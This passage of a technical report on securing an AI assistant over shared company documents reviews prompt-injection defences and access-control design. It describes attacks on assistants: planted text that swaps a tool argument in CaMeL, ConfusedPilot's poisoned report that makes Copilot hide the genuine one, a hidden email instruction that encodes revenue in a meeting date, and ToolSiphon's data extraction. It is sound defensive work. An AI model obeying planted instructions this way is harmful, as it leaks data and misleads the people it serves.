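| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o* | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o* | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| Conseca | 20 tasks of its authors' own, Gemini 1.5 Pro* | No rate; one planted email | 14.0 → 12.0 of 20 |
| AgentSandbox | AgentDojo, GPT-4o* | 44.4% → 4.3% | 83.8% → 82.0% |
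| SEAgent | InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 0% with the defence | About the same, on two other benchmarks |
| Risk-aware causal gating | 80 tasks of its authors' own, seven models* | 25% → 0% | 100% → 100%, where the task needed a risky tool |

Progent has the most informative results, because Shi and colleagues varied its parts. For the figures in the table, they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates come from the policies the model wrote, not from a cautious approver. The first policy, written from the user's request and never updated, reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero, though this assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Three kinds of attack designed to defeat Progent raised its attack rate only slightly.

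GPT-4o is easy to attack, so the improvement looks larger than it would with a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4, also tested with Progent, had far fewer successful attacks to prevent. It followed planted instructions in only 6.8 percent of cases with no defence, and the policy reduced that to 0.5 percent.

In AgentSandbox's detailed results, the undefended attack rate averages 44.35 percent, the figure in the table. The paper's text gives the rate as 58.84 percent, but that is the average share of tasks completed under attack without the defence. With the defence, that share rose to about 65 percent.

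The result for risk-aware causal gating is the weakest evidence of the group, even though it covers the most models. In all seven, the attack success rate fell from exactly 25 percent to zero when gating was added. The 25 percent matches the 20 tasks out of 80 that Iyer and Babu built with a dangerous shortcut, and it comes from an agent whose software already hid most tools. The result shows that the software hides what it should, but it is little help in estimating how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge the authorising facts, the rate returned to 25 percent.

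Conseca's test used a single planted email that told the agent to forward messages about security flaws. The policies blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever its urgent emails requested.

### When the policy is wrong

A model can write a rule that doesn't match the rule's stated purpose. Tsai and Bagdasarian give an example policy that should limit an agent's replies to colleagues at work.com. The pattern checks only that the recipient's address contains "@work.com", so an address at work.com.example.net would also pass. The plain-English reason beside the rule describes the correct restriction, so a reviewer who read only the reasons would miss the mistake.

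A policy can also be too narrow. In the Conseca tests, the policies blocked steps that a task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the simple agent failed to find another way. A narrow policy can also cause omissions, which are harder to notice than refusals. Suppose the support team files some refunds under "chargeback", but Ben's policy allows only the category "refund". Every search succeeds, the summary omits the chargebacks, and Ben has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

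Labels can be wrong in the same way, and `fetch_url` is the tool most likely to be mislabelled. An administrator would naturally label it as a read because it reads a page, and SEAgent's rule against sensitive write and execute operations would then never apply to it. Risk-aware causal gating treats read-only tools as low risk and requires no authorisation for them. Shi and colleagues likewise let their agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely in the AgentDojo tests. This is reasonable for a search of internal tickets, but a web request can carry data out in its URL. Iyer and Babu do tell administrators to consider whether outsiders can observe an action, and by that test `fetch_url` should get the highest risk level.

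### Research that nobody can plan

Ben's question specifies almost exactly which documents the assistant needs. But suppose Ana asks the assistant to find out whether the acquisition target has any problems that the memo missed. A complaint in a ticket may lead the assistant to a lawsuit, then to a court's website, and then to a supplier nobody had heard of. A policy written in advance would have to allow nearly everything or stop the work after the first step.

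Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit, using the example of an agent told to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. A model that cannot read the email cannot predict which actions to allow. If it allows them all, an instruction planted in the email is treated as part of the task, as happened in the one task where Conseca let the agent forward messages.

Progent's expansions could help, though they interrupt the user for approval. Only 6 percent of its policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but many AgentDojo tasks state a clear goal from the start. Ana's investigation would probably need approval far more often, and she would have to judge each new collection or website based on documents she has not read.

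### Two permitted calls that leak together

Even a well-defined task can need a dangerous combination of tools. Ana's comparison of the offer with a rival's published accounts requires both `search_kb` and `fetch_url`, so the policy has to allow both. A customer who plants a hostile ticket can then steal the offer price by getting the assistant to combine the two tools, even though each call complies with its rule. Limiting which sites the assistant can fetch would help, though attackers have found ways around such limits.

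Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones, and Tsai and Bagdasarian list individually harmless actions that cause harm in combination as an open problem. The risk levels in Iyer and Babu also apply to one tool at a time. Fixing the order of the steps in advance doesn't prevent every attack, because an attacker can still change the arguments passed to a tool. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on CaMeL, a system that fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside text. In their example, a homeowner asked CaMeL to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL followed its plan, reading the message and granting access, but planted text had replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's.

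SEAgent's rules do cover sequences, since each one describes a path from one tool to another. The company could write a rule that denies `fetch_url` once `search_kb` has returned anything. Under that rule, the assistant could fetch the rival's accounts and then read the memo, but it could not go back to the web for a figure it had missed.

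## How are each user's rights enforced when everyone shares one index?

Ben's refund policy limits the assistant to October's tickets, but the search service still has to check which of those tickets Ben may read. His token identifies him, but the service also needs a record of who may read each chunk. In a shared index, which holds documents with different access rights for different users, that record has to come from the system where the company keeps the originals.

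### From SharePoint to the index

Suppose the acquisition memo is a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. SharePoint arranges files in sites, libraries and folders, and a file inherits its folder's permissions unless someone has given it permissions of its own. A vector index has no such hierarchy, so if the company copies only the memo's text into it, the index has no record of who may read the memo.

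Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline that copies the permissions too. It would process the memo as follows:

1. The pipeline reads the memo and its permissions through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and works out who has access once inheritance is taken into account.
2. It converts each person and group to an object ID, a fixed identifier in Microsoft Entra, the company's login directory. Email addresses change when people change their names, but object IDs do not.
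3. It stores these IDs with the text of each chunk.

A chunk of the memo then looks like this, with readable names in place of the real IDs:

```
{
  "content":       "The board approved an offer of ...",
  "document_id":   "memo-0417",
  "allowedUsers":  ["chief-executive"],
  "allowedGroups": ["finance-leads"]
}
```

Every chunk needs its own copy of the access rights, because a search returns chunks and the filter checks only those chunks. In the documentation for its ready-made SharePoint indexer, Microsoft warns that a chunk without these fields can't reach the right caller. That failure hides the memo from Ana, but in a custom filter that treats an empty list as "public", the same mistake would show the memo to Ben.

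The sample code in Microsoft's design needs correction before anyone copies it. It joins the group IDs into one string, but its filter requires a list. A test with a user who has access only through a group would catch this error.

The pipeline's account has to read every document it indexes, so it closely resembles `kb-reader`. It is less dangerous because no model chooses what the pipeline does, so a hostile ticket cannot redirect it. Microsoft also restricts the account with the Sites.Selected permission, which lets it read only the sites an administrator has explicitly granted.

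The ready-made indexer, still a preview feature, doesn't copy every SharePoint permission into the index. It doesn't support guests or links that open a file to the whole organisation, so some people won't find files they are allowed to open. It also ignores SharePoint's Information Management policies. If the company uses one of these to restrict a file, the index may return that file to someone who couldn't open it in SharePoint.

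### The check when Ana asks

When Ana asks about the offer price, the application sends her token along with the query. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the search service takes her ID from the token, fetches her group memberships from Graph and builds a filter. Let U(c) and G(c) be the user and group IDs stored with chunk c. Ana may read c if

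ana ∈ U(c) or groups(ana) ∩ G(c) ≠ ∅

Ana belongs to `finance-leads`, so the memo passes. Ben matches neither list, and the memo stays out of his results.

The service adds this filter to any filter already in the query, so the model can narrow the search but cannot widen Ana's access. If Graph is unavailable, the service returns an error instead of a partly filtered result.

The service now returns only public documents when the user's token is missing. Two preview versions from 2025 returned everything to any application with a valid service key, and Microsoft changed this in November 2025. A developer who forgot to send the token before then would have rebuilt `kb-reader` without noticing. Administrators with a separate permission can still request unfiltered results to investigate problems. The assistant's account should never hold that permission.

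Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar service that accepts the user's email address instead of a token. The service cannot verify the address, so AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes the feature as filtering and states that it is not a security boundary. The application, not the model, must therefore supply the address.

### Rights stored as relationships

Copying permissions to chunks makes some small changes expensive. If the company removes a group from a folder of 500 files, the pipeline has to update every chunk of every file. Relationship-based access control avoids this by storing the rights in a separate service as a set of linked facts:

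- Ana is a member of `finance-leads`.
- `finance-leads` can view the folder "Acquisitions".
- The memo is in the folder "Acquisitions".

Suppose the service records that Ana belongs to a group, that the group can view a folder, and that the folder contains a memo. A rule lets anyone who can view a folder view the documents in it. To decide whether Ana may read the memo, the service follows the links from her to the memo. Each indexed chunk of the memo needs only the document's ID, and removing the group's access to the folder means deleting only the record that grants it.

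OpenFGA and SpiceDB are open-source services of this kind. *RAG with Access Control* (Maheshwar, 2026) traces SpiceDB's design to Zanzibar, the system Google built to manage permissions across its own products. Maheshwar demonstrates a revocation with two documents and a user called Kim, who asks how many paid holidays the company offers and receives the answer. After Maheshwar deletes the record that lets Kim view the relevant document, the same question no longer retrieves it. This small test shows only that the mechanism works, and Maheshwar is employed by AuthZed, which develops SpiceDB.

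Both services can either list every document a user may read or check particular documents. The application can pass the list to the vector search as a filter, or it can run the search first and then check the results. OpenFGA suggests using the list when a user has access to relatively few documents. If Ben may read 1,200 of the company's 60,000 documents, his list is manageable, but each of Ana's searches would have to include 40,000 IDs.

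### Where the check can run

A vector search usually saves time by comparing the question with only some of the chunks. The most common index, HNSW, is a graph that links each chunk to others with similar meanings. The search follows these links towards chunks closer to the question and keeps a limited list of the best candidates it has met. It can miss some of the best matches, and recall is the share of them that it finds. When access rights apply, recall is measured against the best matches among the chunks that the user may read.

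The company can apply Ben's rights at several points:

| Arrangement | How Ben's search runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search of readable chunks | The software selects Ben's chunks and compares the question with each one | Slow for users who may read most of a large index |
| Filter inside the vector search | The search moves through the whole graph but keeps only chunks Ben may read | Can miss good matches when few chunks pass |
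| Post-filtering | The search ignores rights, and other code then discards what Ben may not read | Can leave too few results, or none |
| Separate index for each group | The search covers only the indexes for Ben's groups | Stores shared documents several times |

The first two are forms of pre-filtering, because the rights take effect before or during the search. A separate index has one security advantage over the other arrangements, which is that an index that doesn't contain the memo cannot return it, even if a developer forgets a filter. The company might therefore keep acquisitions and payroll in their own indexes and use one shared index for everything else.

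### The arithmetic of post-filtering

Suppose Ben may read 2 percent of the chunks and, for the moment, that his rights have nothing to do with which chunks are relevant. If the search returns n chunks and he may read a share p of the index, then

expected readable chunks = np = 50 × 0.02 = 1

probability of none = (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The top 50 results therefore contain one readable chunk on average, and about 36 percent of the time they contain none. To average ten readable chunks, the search has to return 10 / 0.02 = 500 results. Even then, Ben would get fewer than ten about 46 percent of the time. Getting at least ten in 95 percent of searches would take almost 800 results.

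OpenFGA's guide advises requesting two or three times as many candidates as the application needs. An application that needs ten chunks would request at most 30, and 55 percent of the time Ben would be allowed to read none of them. The advice suits someone like Ana, who is allowed to read two-thirds of the index and can expect ten readable chunks from 15 candidates. Maheshwar's sample code fetches four candidates before checking permissions, which is enough for a demonstration but would leave Ben with nothing 92 percent of the time.

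In practice, access rights depend on the subject, because departments mostly write about their own work and restrict those documents to their own staff. If Ben asks about refunds, the closest chunks are mostly support tickets, and he may read many of them. If he asks about the hiring freeze, the closest chunks come from finance and personnel files, and he may not be allowed to read any of the top 500. If the public announcement about the freeze ranked 600th, post-filtering those 500 results would miss it, while pre-filtering would find it.

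Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, measure this effect by comparing the share of a question's nearest neighbours that pass the filter with the share of the whole index that passes:

r = local share / global share

ρ = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

If Ben is allowed to read 20 of the 50 chunks nearest to his refund question, the local share is 40 percent, r is 20 and ρ is about 0.9. If he is allowed to read none of the 50 nearest to his hiring question, ρ is −1. A ρ of 0 means that the filter and the question are unrelated, which is the assumption used in the arithmetic above.

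In every system that Amanbayev and colleagues tested, recall was higher for questions with a higher ρ. They filtered by film ratings and vote counts, which on average had almost no connection with the text. For access rights, that connection probably varies much more from question to question, so the company should test its search with real questions from each department, including questions about other departments' work.

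### Does post-filtering show forbidden text to the model?

Security advice often treats post-filtering (filtering after retrieval) as a leak in itself. Microsoft's SharePoint design lists it as a pitfall because the data has already reached the application, and says authorisation should always come before retrieval. Many developers take this to mean that the model sees the forbidden text.

Whether restricted text reaches the model depends on when the permission check runs. Auth0's *Authorization for RAG* describes an application that fetches candidates from the vector database, checks each one against the user's permissions and sends the model only those that pass. If a user's search returns 50 chunks and the user is allowed to read only one, the other 49 never enter the context window.

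Microsoft is right that the forbidden text reaches the application. It can end up in a debugging log or a cache, and a bug in the application can expose it. Pre-filtering keeps the text out of the application, which is a good reason to prefer this method for very sensitive files.

The model sees forbidden text if the check comes too late. This happens when a developer puts all 50 chunks in the context window and instructs the model to use only those Ben may read, or removes forbidden documents only from the list of sources under the answer. It also happens if another model summarises the candidates before the check and the summary goes into the context. If a vendor's search tool passes its results straight to the model, the company cannot add a post-filter, so the search itself must enforce the rights.

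### Speed and recall in tests

Filtering inside a graph search is harder than it sounds, because the search often has to pass through forbidden chunks to reach permitted ones. In many implementations both kinds compete for places on the same candidate list. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate how much longer the list must be to maintain recall:

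λ = chunks in the index / chunks in it that the user may read

For Ben, λ is 50, so a search that normally keeps 50 candidates would have to keep 2,500. The time spent on that part of the search would grow roughly in proportion.

Amanbayev and colleagues tested three widely used systems on collections of up to 2.6 million texts: FAISS, a search library; Milvus, a vector database; and pgvector, an extension to the PostgreSQL database. Recall generally fell as the filter became stricter, whether the system filtered before or after the search. Milvus maintained recall best. It keeps separate lists of permitted chunks and chunks it needs only for navigation. When the filter excludes more than 93 percent of the chunks, it stops using the graph and compares the question with every remaining chunk, which guarantees perfect recall and typically takes 1 to 5 milliseconds for each segment of the data.

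*EMA* (2026) reports that Milvus switches to direct scanning when less than 3 percent of the chunks pass the filter, rather than 7 percent. Ben's 2 percent is below both thresholds, so Milvus should search his chunks exactly. The company's index is small enough for exact search in any case. If each of its 60,000 documents produces ten chunks, Ben may read 12,000 of the 600,000 chunks, and comparing a question with 12,000 lists of 256 numbers takes about three million multiplications.

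With pgvector, the database chooses between an approximate search followed by a filter and an exact search of the permitted rows. Amanbayev and colleagues found that it often chose the approximate search when the exact one would have given perfect recall in about the same time. A company that uses pgvector should check which plan the database picks for searches by someone like Ben.

*Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) found that FAISS's ordinary HNSW index performed best when more than half the items passed the filter, as they do for Ana. When few items pass, as for Ben, post-filtering loses speed faster than other methods, according to *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025). Post-filtering is therefore reasonable for Ana but poor for Ben, though both use the same index.

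Those tests filtered by attributes such as labels and ratings. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) tested access rights, using a million Wikipedia passages and artificial permissions for 1,000 users in 100 roles. A separate index for each role needed 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a shared index. A separate index for each combination of roles needed up to 408 times the storage of a shared index, with little further gain in speed.

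HoneyBee is a compromise that copies only some documents into separate partitions. When permissions followed a company hierarchy and users could read 3.6 percent of the collection on average, it answered queries six times faster than post-filtering at the same 95 percent recall, but used 1.4 times the storage. When the roles were random, it was only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the storage. When users could read 28.5 percent on average, post-filtering was already about as fast as an index for each role.

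Han and colleagues divide the documents more finely, into blocks in which every document may be read by exactly the same roles, and then copy or merge blocks within a storage limit. They report searches 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee's when each query uses one role. They were testing their own system, but they agree with Zhong and colleagues that a single shared index is better for users who may read much of the collection.

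### How copied rights go stale

Suppose the indexing pipeline starts at two every morning and takes an hour. At nine on Monday morning, the company removes Ana's group from the memo's permissions. SharePoint blocks her access at once, but the assistant can still find the memo for her until about three on Tuesday morning, 18 hours later. The longest delay is the interval between runs plus the length of a run. Microsoft's customer accepted a limited delay like this. A company can shorten the delay by having SharePoint trigger an update whenever permissions change.

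Removing Ana from the group can take effect much sooner than removing the group from the memo. If the chunks store the group's ID and the service looks up her current groups at each query, her access ends as soon as any cached membership expires. But if the pipeline replaced the group with a list of its members, Ana stays on that list until the pipeline runs again.

Nested groups complicate the lookup. Ana might belong to `deal-team`, which is a member of `finance-leads`. A service that looks up only her direct groups would hide the memo from her. AWS's service resolves such chains when it copies the permissions. In Microsoft's SharePoint design, the filter only grants access, so a missed group would hide documents, although Microsoft warns that failing to expand groups causes "silent overexposure". Overexposure is more likely when the pipeline has expanded a group and its copy still includes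 people who have left.

The shared index can keep outdated folder permissions indefinitely. Microsoft's ready-made indexer detects a change to a file's own permissions at its next successful run, but it misses changes that the file inherits from a folder, library or site until an administrator requests a resynchronisation. If the company removes Ben's access to a folder of 500 files and nobody makes that request, the assistant can keep quoting those files to him.

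The pipeline can also miss a deletion if it visits only the files that still exist. The deleted document's chunks then stay in the index with their old permissions. The company needs a regular job that compares the document IDs in the index with those in SharePoint and removes the chunks of any document no longer in SharePoint.

A relationship-based service avoids these delays only if it holds the original permissions. According to OpenFGA's guide, when documents live in an outside system such as SharePoint, the company has to synchronise permissions from that system. A check against OpenFGA can then return immediately but rely on outdated permissions.

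### Copied rights or a live check

AWS combines both approaches. Its service first filters the search with the permissions it copied from SharePoint, then checks the user's current access to each remaining document in SharePoint. If ten documents remain, the service makes ten live checks. Without the first filter, it would need about 500 for Ben. AWS says changes to a user's access typically take effect within about two minutes.

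The live check can only remove documents. If the company gives Ben access to a new file on Monday morning, the copied permissions still exclude it until the next run. This remaining delay inconveniences Ben but does not leak documents.

The live check also makes each search depend on SharePoint. If AWS's certificate for SharePoint expires, the service denies access to every document without returning an error, so Ana might conclude that the company has no memo. Microsoft's service returns an error when its group lookup fails, which is more disruptive but harder to mistake for an answer.

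The company can also leave the search to SharePoint. Microsoft offers a remote SharePoint source that respects document permissions without extra configuration, and recommends it to customers who need SharePoint's full permission model and sensitivity labels. This approach doesn't rely on copied permissions that can become outdated. But the source covers only SharePoint, so if the support tickets are in another system, Ana's question about the acquisition and the shared customer's complaints would still need a second search with its own permission check.

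## What does per-user authorisation leave exposed?

Even if every check described so far works, Ben can still learn things that nobody meant him to know, and a customer can still steal the offer price. Working checks mean that each search carries the right token, the copied permissions match SharePoint, and `search_kb` returns only chunks that the person asking may read.

### Files that nobody meant to share

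Per-user authorisation does not protect files whose access rights at the source are broader than anyone intended, a problem security teams call oversharing. For example, a personnel manager might have saved a spreadsheet of salaries in 2023 in a folder that the whole company can open. Ben has had the right to read it ever since, but he would have had to find the right site, folder and file. Now he asks the assistant what team leaders in support earn. The spreadsheet is the best match for his question, and the access list includes him through the all-staff group, so the assistant gives him the figures.

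*AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, warns that similarity search can bring up sensitive information that ordinary application permissions hid, but it gives no measurements. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had found it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. The report is evidence that oversharing happens, but it doesn't show how often. Netskope's alerts don't show this either. They count answers that the user had no right to see, so they would probably miss Ben's salary question, which the access list allows.

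Correcting the folder's permissions fixes the underlying problem. The company can find the worst cases before launch by logging in as an ordinary employee and asking the assistant about salaries, redundancies and acquisitions. It can also exclude the personnel site when registering the assistant, so that a mistake in that site's permissions doesn't affect search. *AGL-1* recommends logging the reason for each decision to allow or refuse a document. If the log shows that Ben received the spreadsheet through the all-staff group, an administrator knows which permission to change.

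### How much one account can collect

A user with correct access rights can still take far more information than his job requires. If Ben were about to join a competitor, he might want to take the support team's knowledge with him. Copying 1,200 documents by hand would be slow, but he could ask the assistant for their contents.

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes ToolSiphon, a program that automates this. Like an ordinary user, ToolSiphon can only ask questions and read the final answers. It first compares the descriptions of an agent's tools to find what distinguishes the target tool, so that its questions lead the agent to use that tool. It then picks out names, identifiers and figures from each answer and builds the next question around them, which steers the search towards records not yet returned.

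In the main tests, each tool drew on 200 records and ToolSiphon was limited to 200 questions. It recovered an average of 74.3 percent of the records when the attacker knew what the agent's other tools did, and 66.3 percent when the attacker had to guess. Honest use also exposes many records. On a collection of medical records, 200 questions from a medical examination recovered 41 percent, compared with ToolSiphon's 82 percent, and 1,000 such questions recovered 53 percent.

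One question per record is a generous allowance. When Zang and colleagues enlarged the collections to 700 and then 1,000 records but kept the number of questions the same, ToolSiphon recovered a smaller share of the records. Ben's 1,200 documents contain about 12,000 chunks, so he would probably have to ask thousands of questions.

In a separate test, Zang and colleagues divided the records among three membership levels and had the tool's own server filter them by account. ToolSiphon recovered no records above its account's level, but it did recover about 69 percent of those the account was allowed to read. Telling the agent to refuse extraction requests was much weaker protection than filtering by account. It reduced recovery of the medical records only from 82 to 58 percent, because each question looked normal by itself.

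Zang and colleagues conclude that defences should account for what a user has received over many questions. The search service is well placed to do this because it has a record of which documents it returned. If Ben usually draws on 20 documents a day and one morning receives 400, the service can alert someone or stop returning documents. But he could stay under any such limit by spreading his questions over several months.

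The same paper audits how many tools can restrict access to their data. Zang and colleagues collected 6,835 tools and classed 4,626 as knowledge-based, meaning that they return information from an underlying source. They then used GPT-5.1 to check each tool's documentation for fine-grained controls, such as limits by document, row, user or role, and did not count keys that grant access to the whole tool.

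| Where the tools came from | Knowledge-based tools | No fine-grained control documented |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol servers | 1,938 | 1,265 (65.3%) |
| Web programming interfaces (REST APIs) | 1,695 | 976 (57.6%) |
| LlamaIndex, a software library | 993 | 359 (36.2%) |
| Total | 4,626 | 2,600 (56.2%) |

The other 43.8 percent documented some such control. Because documentation can omit things, the group also had a coding agent inspect the code of 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents. It found no fine-grained control in 560 of them (76.2 percent). The system behind a plugin may still apply its own permissions, as SharePoint would if the plugin sent Ben's token. The paper's main text says that these tools "lack tool-level permissions", which is stronger than the evidence supports; the wording in the appendix is more careful. The audit gives buyers a reason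 to ask whether a tool's credential opens everything, as the key to `kb-reader` does.

### Summaries, cached answers and memory

A document's access rights do not automatically pass to text derived from it. Microsoft built its SharePoint pipeline for a customer that wanted tailored briefings prepared in advance for several groups of users, often from highly sensitive files. Suppose the company's software writes a similar briefing every Sunday from 30 documents, including the acquisition memo, and saves it in a folder that all managers can open. The briefing is a new file and inherits the folder's permissions, so every manager can now read the offer price, even though the memo's access list has not changed.

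If R(d) is the set of people who may read document d, the people who may safely read a briefing made from documents d₁ to dₙ are

R(briefing) = R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

A single restricted source therefore restricts the whole briefing. The company can avoid this by writing a separate briefing for each group, using only documents that everyone in the group may read. It should also store the list of sources with each briefing, so that the software can withdraw the briefing if someone later restricts a source.

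Employees also create derived documents by hand. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user can save an answer from Microsoft's Copilot in a new document, which Copilot then uses to answer other people. The copy remains even if someone deletes the original. The paper focuses on false information, but a confidential price would spread in the same way.

Cached answers can bypass the permission check. To save money, a developer might store answers and reuse them for similar questions. If Ana asks about the offer price and Ben later asks something similar, the software can return Ana's answer without running a search. The developer could keep a separate cache for each user, or store each answer's sources and check Ben's rights to all of them before reusing it. The source check also has to confirm that the documents still exist. In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues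 found that Copilot went on using deleted documents for a time because it worked from an indexed copy.

Many assistants also keep a memory of notes that carry over between conversations. If the assistant's memory for Ana includes the offer price, the price will still be there after the company removes her from `finance-leads`. A memory shared by a team is worse, since it works as a second index with no access lists. Zang and colleagues cite MEXTRA, earlier research that extracted an agent's stored memory through ordinary conversation. Like briefings, these notes need a record of their sources and a check before each use.

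### Models trained on restricted documents

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the company's own documents. There is then no separate document to filter out when Ben asks a question, because what the model learned from the memo is spread through its parameters. The model may repeat or paraphrase the memo.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the usual defences offer no guarantee here. Removing duplicates and personal details from the training documents makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out. An output filter can look for card numbers but cannot identify the document that led the model to write a given sentence. Differential privacy, which adds randomness during training, provides a mathematical bound. In its basic form, including or leaving out one document changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε,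 where a smaller ε means more privacy. For k documents the bound weakens to e^(kε). With ε = 1 and 200 finance reports that Ben may not read, the bound is e²⁰⁰, which is too large to give any useful protection. Bhatt and colleagues think that making ε small enough to cover all 200 would leave a model too poor to use.

Their rule is that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training set. The company then has to choose between more documents and more users. Imagine 300 handbook pages that finance, support and sales may all read, 500 product guides for support and sales, and 200 reports for finance alone. Bhatt and colleagues treat each distinct access list as a candidate group of users and collect every document that the whole group may read. They add any other users who may read all of those documents, and then choose the candidate with the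 most pairs of one user group and one document:

| Who may use the model | Training documents | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, support and sales | 300 | 900 |
| Support and sales | 800 | 1,600 |
| Finance | 500 | 500 |

The method would train a model for support and sales on 800 documents, and Ana could not use that model. The method is a shortcut, because no known algorithm finds the best choice quickly in every case. Microsoft offers a version of the method in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a customer's documents. Bhatt and colleagues leave the problem of changing permissions to future work. If the company removed sales staff's access to one product guide after training, it would have to withdraw the model from sales or retrain it.

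### An answer that several people read

Ana and Ben are both in a chat channel for planning support staff. Ana asks the assistant there why the company has frozen hiring. The software sends her token, `search_kb` correctly returns the memo, and the assistant posts an explanation that mentions the acquisition. Ben also reads the explanation, but the search service checked only Ana's rights.

The assistant should use only documents that every member of the channel may read:

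usable documents = U(Ana) ∩ U(Ben) ∩ A ∩ T

A is still the set of documents for which the company has registered the assistant, and T is still the set that the task needs. If Ana may read 900 of Ben's 1,200 documents, the assistant can use in the channel at most those 900 of the 40,000 documents it could search for her in private.

When a tool answers a group, the only safe rule is to limit it to documents that every member can open. Any other document is closed to at least one member, and once it enters the context window, the model may quote it, paraphrase it or draw conclusions from it. Code cannot reliably detect every such use in the finished answer.

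Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to emails and shared documents. If Ana asks for a draft reply to Ben with a third colleague copied in, all three must have access to whatever the assistant retrieves. If one recipient is an outsider, the assistant can use only documents that the outsider may read. In a channel with 500 members, the rule may leave little beyond the staff handbook. The assistant could then answer in the channel from documents every member can read and send Ana a fuller answer privately. It should not say in the channel that Ana can see more, because Ben would learn that there is material he can't see.

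Channel membership changes too. Someone who joins next month may be able to scroll back to today's answer, so the company must either hide earlier answers from new members or check their access rights before adding them. If Ana invites Ben into a private conversation with the assistant, the context window may already contain the memo, so the software has to start a new conversation for the two of them.

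Bhatt and colleagues allow Ana to approve the use of a document that the other readers may not open. She has to approve the document before the model reads it, because approving the finished text is not enough. In their example, Bob sends Alice an email with a concealed instruction, and her assistant drafts a reply that suggests a meeting on the seventh of May. The date encodes a project's revenue of seven million dollars. Alice sees nothing odd and sends the reply. Bhatt and colleagues give no success rate for this attack, but the example shows why a person reading the draft might not catch it.

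### What the index gives away

The lists of numbers in a vector index can reveal the text they were computed from. Anyone who obtains the list for a chunk of the memo and can run the same embedding model can test guesses against it. If a thief knows that the chunk reads "The board approved an offer of" some number of millions, he can embed the sentence with every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and compare each result with the stolen list. The correct sentence produces a similarity of almost exactly 1.

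A thief who knows less can start with a rough guess and keep each change of wording that raises the similarity. Researchers have trained models that automate this process, called embedding inversion, and recover short passages almost word for word. Long chunks should be harder to recover, since 256 numbers represent up to 800 tokens. The company should still protect the lists as carefully as the documents, including in backups and at any vendor that stores "only the vectors". `search_kb` doesn't need to return the lists to the assistant.

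Search results can also reveal that hidden documents exist. If the service filters after the search but reports "50 results, 1 shown", Ben learns that 49 other chunks matched. If it keeps the original rank numbers and his results are ranked 1, 7 and 12, he can infer from the gaps that hidden chunks matched. He might work out which company his employer wants to buy by searching for different company names. The service should count and number the results only after removing those he may not read.

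Relevance scores are a less obvious source of leaks. The cosine formula uses only the question and one chunk, so hidden documents do not affect Ben's scores. Many services combine it with keyword search, which gives rare words more weight. A simple version of that weight is

weight = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of documents in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Ben could write a document containing a suspected project name and then search for it. If his is the only one among 60,000, the weight is ln 60,000, or about 11.0. If 20 hidden documents also contain the name, it falls to about 8.0. The leak depends on the service showing its scores and computing n over the whole index. Hiding the scores removes the direct reading, though the order of results may still give a weaker hint.

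Timing could reveal hidden documents in a similar way. A service that keeps fetching candidates until it has ten chunks the user is allowed to read takes longer when many hidden chunks match. This delay would be hard to measure through an assistant, because the model's response time varies so much, but a user who can call the search service directly has a better chance. Error messages can reveal hidden documents more directly. If Ben requests `memo-0417` by number and gets "access denied", he learns that the memo exists, so the service should give the same answer as it would for a document that doesn't exist.

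### Documents that colleagues plant

A user's permission to read a document does not indicate who wrote it or why. If Ben writes a file and shares it with Ana, `search_kb` will correctly include it in her results.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested what a dishonest employee could do with such a file, using SharePoint and Microsoft 365 Copilot as they worked in 2024. In their invented company, a saleswoman wants her director to close a profitable region, so she shares a false sales report with him. Copilot first presented both her report and the genuine one, with links, and the director would have noticed the conflict. After she added a sentence claiming that her report took priority over all others, Copilot gave only the false figures and did not mention the genuine report.

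Other added sentences made Copilot omit the link to its source or refuse to answer questions on the topic. The saleswoman needed no access to the director's other files. The effect was delayed because Copilot first had to index the new document, and the delay grew with the number of documents on the subject. This was a controlled experiment, so it shows that an insider could do this but not that anyone had done it to a real company.

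RoyChowdhury and colleagues propose better validation of documents, stricter access control and better management of cached copies. The company can also deal with the missing links by using ordinary code to list, under every answer, the chunks that the software placed in the context window and their authors, whatever the model writes. For questions about money, the company could limit the search to a collection that only finance can edit. Ben would then need permission to write to that collection, which is separate from permission to read it.

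### EchoLeak and the outsider's email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their files, chats and mailboxes. Only employees can use it, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

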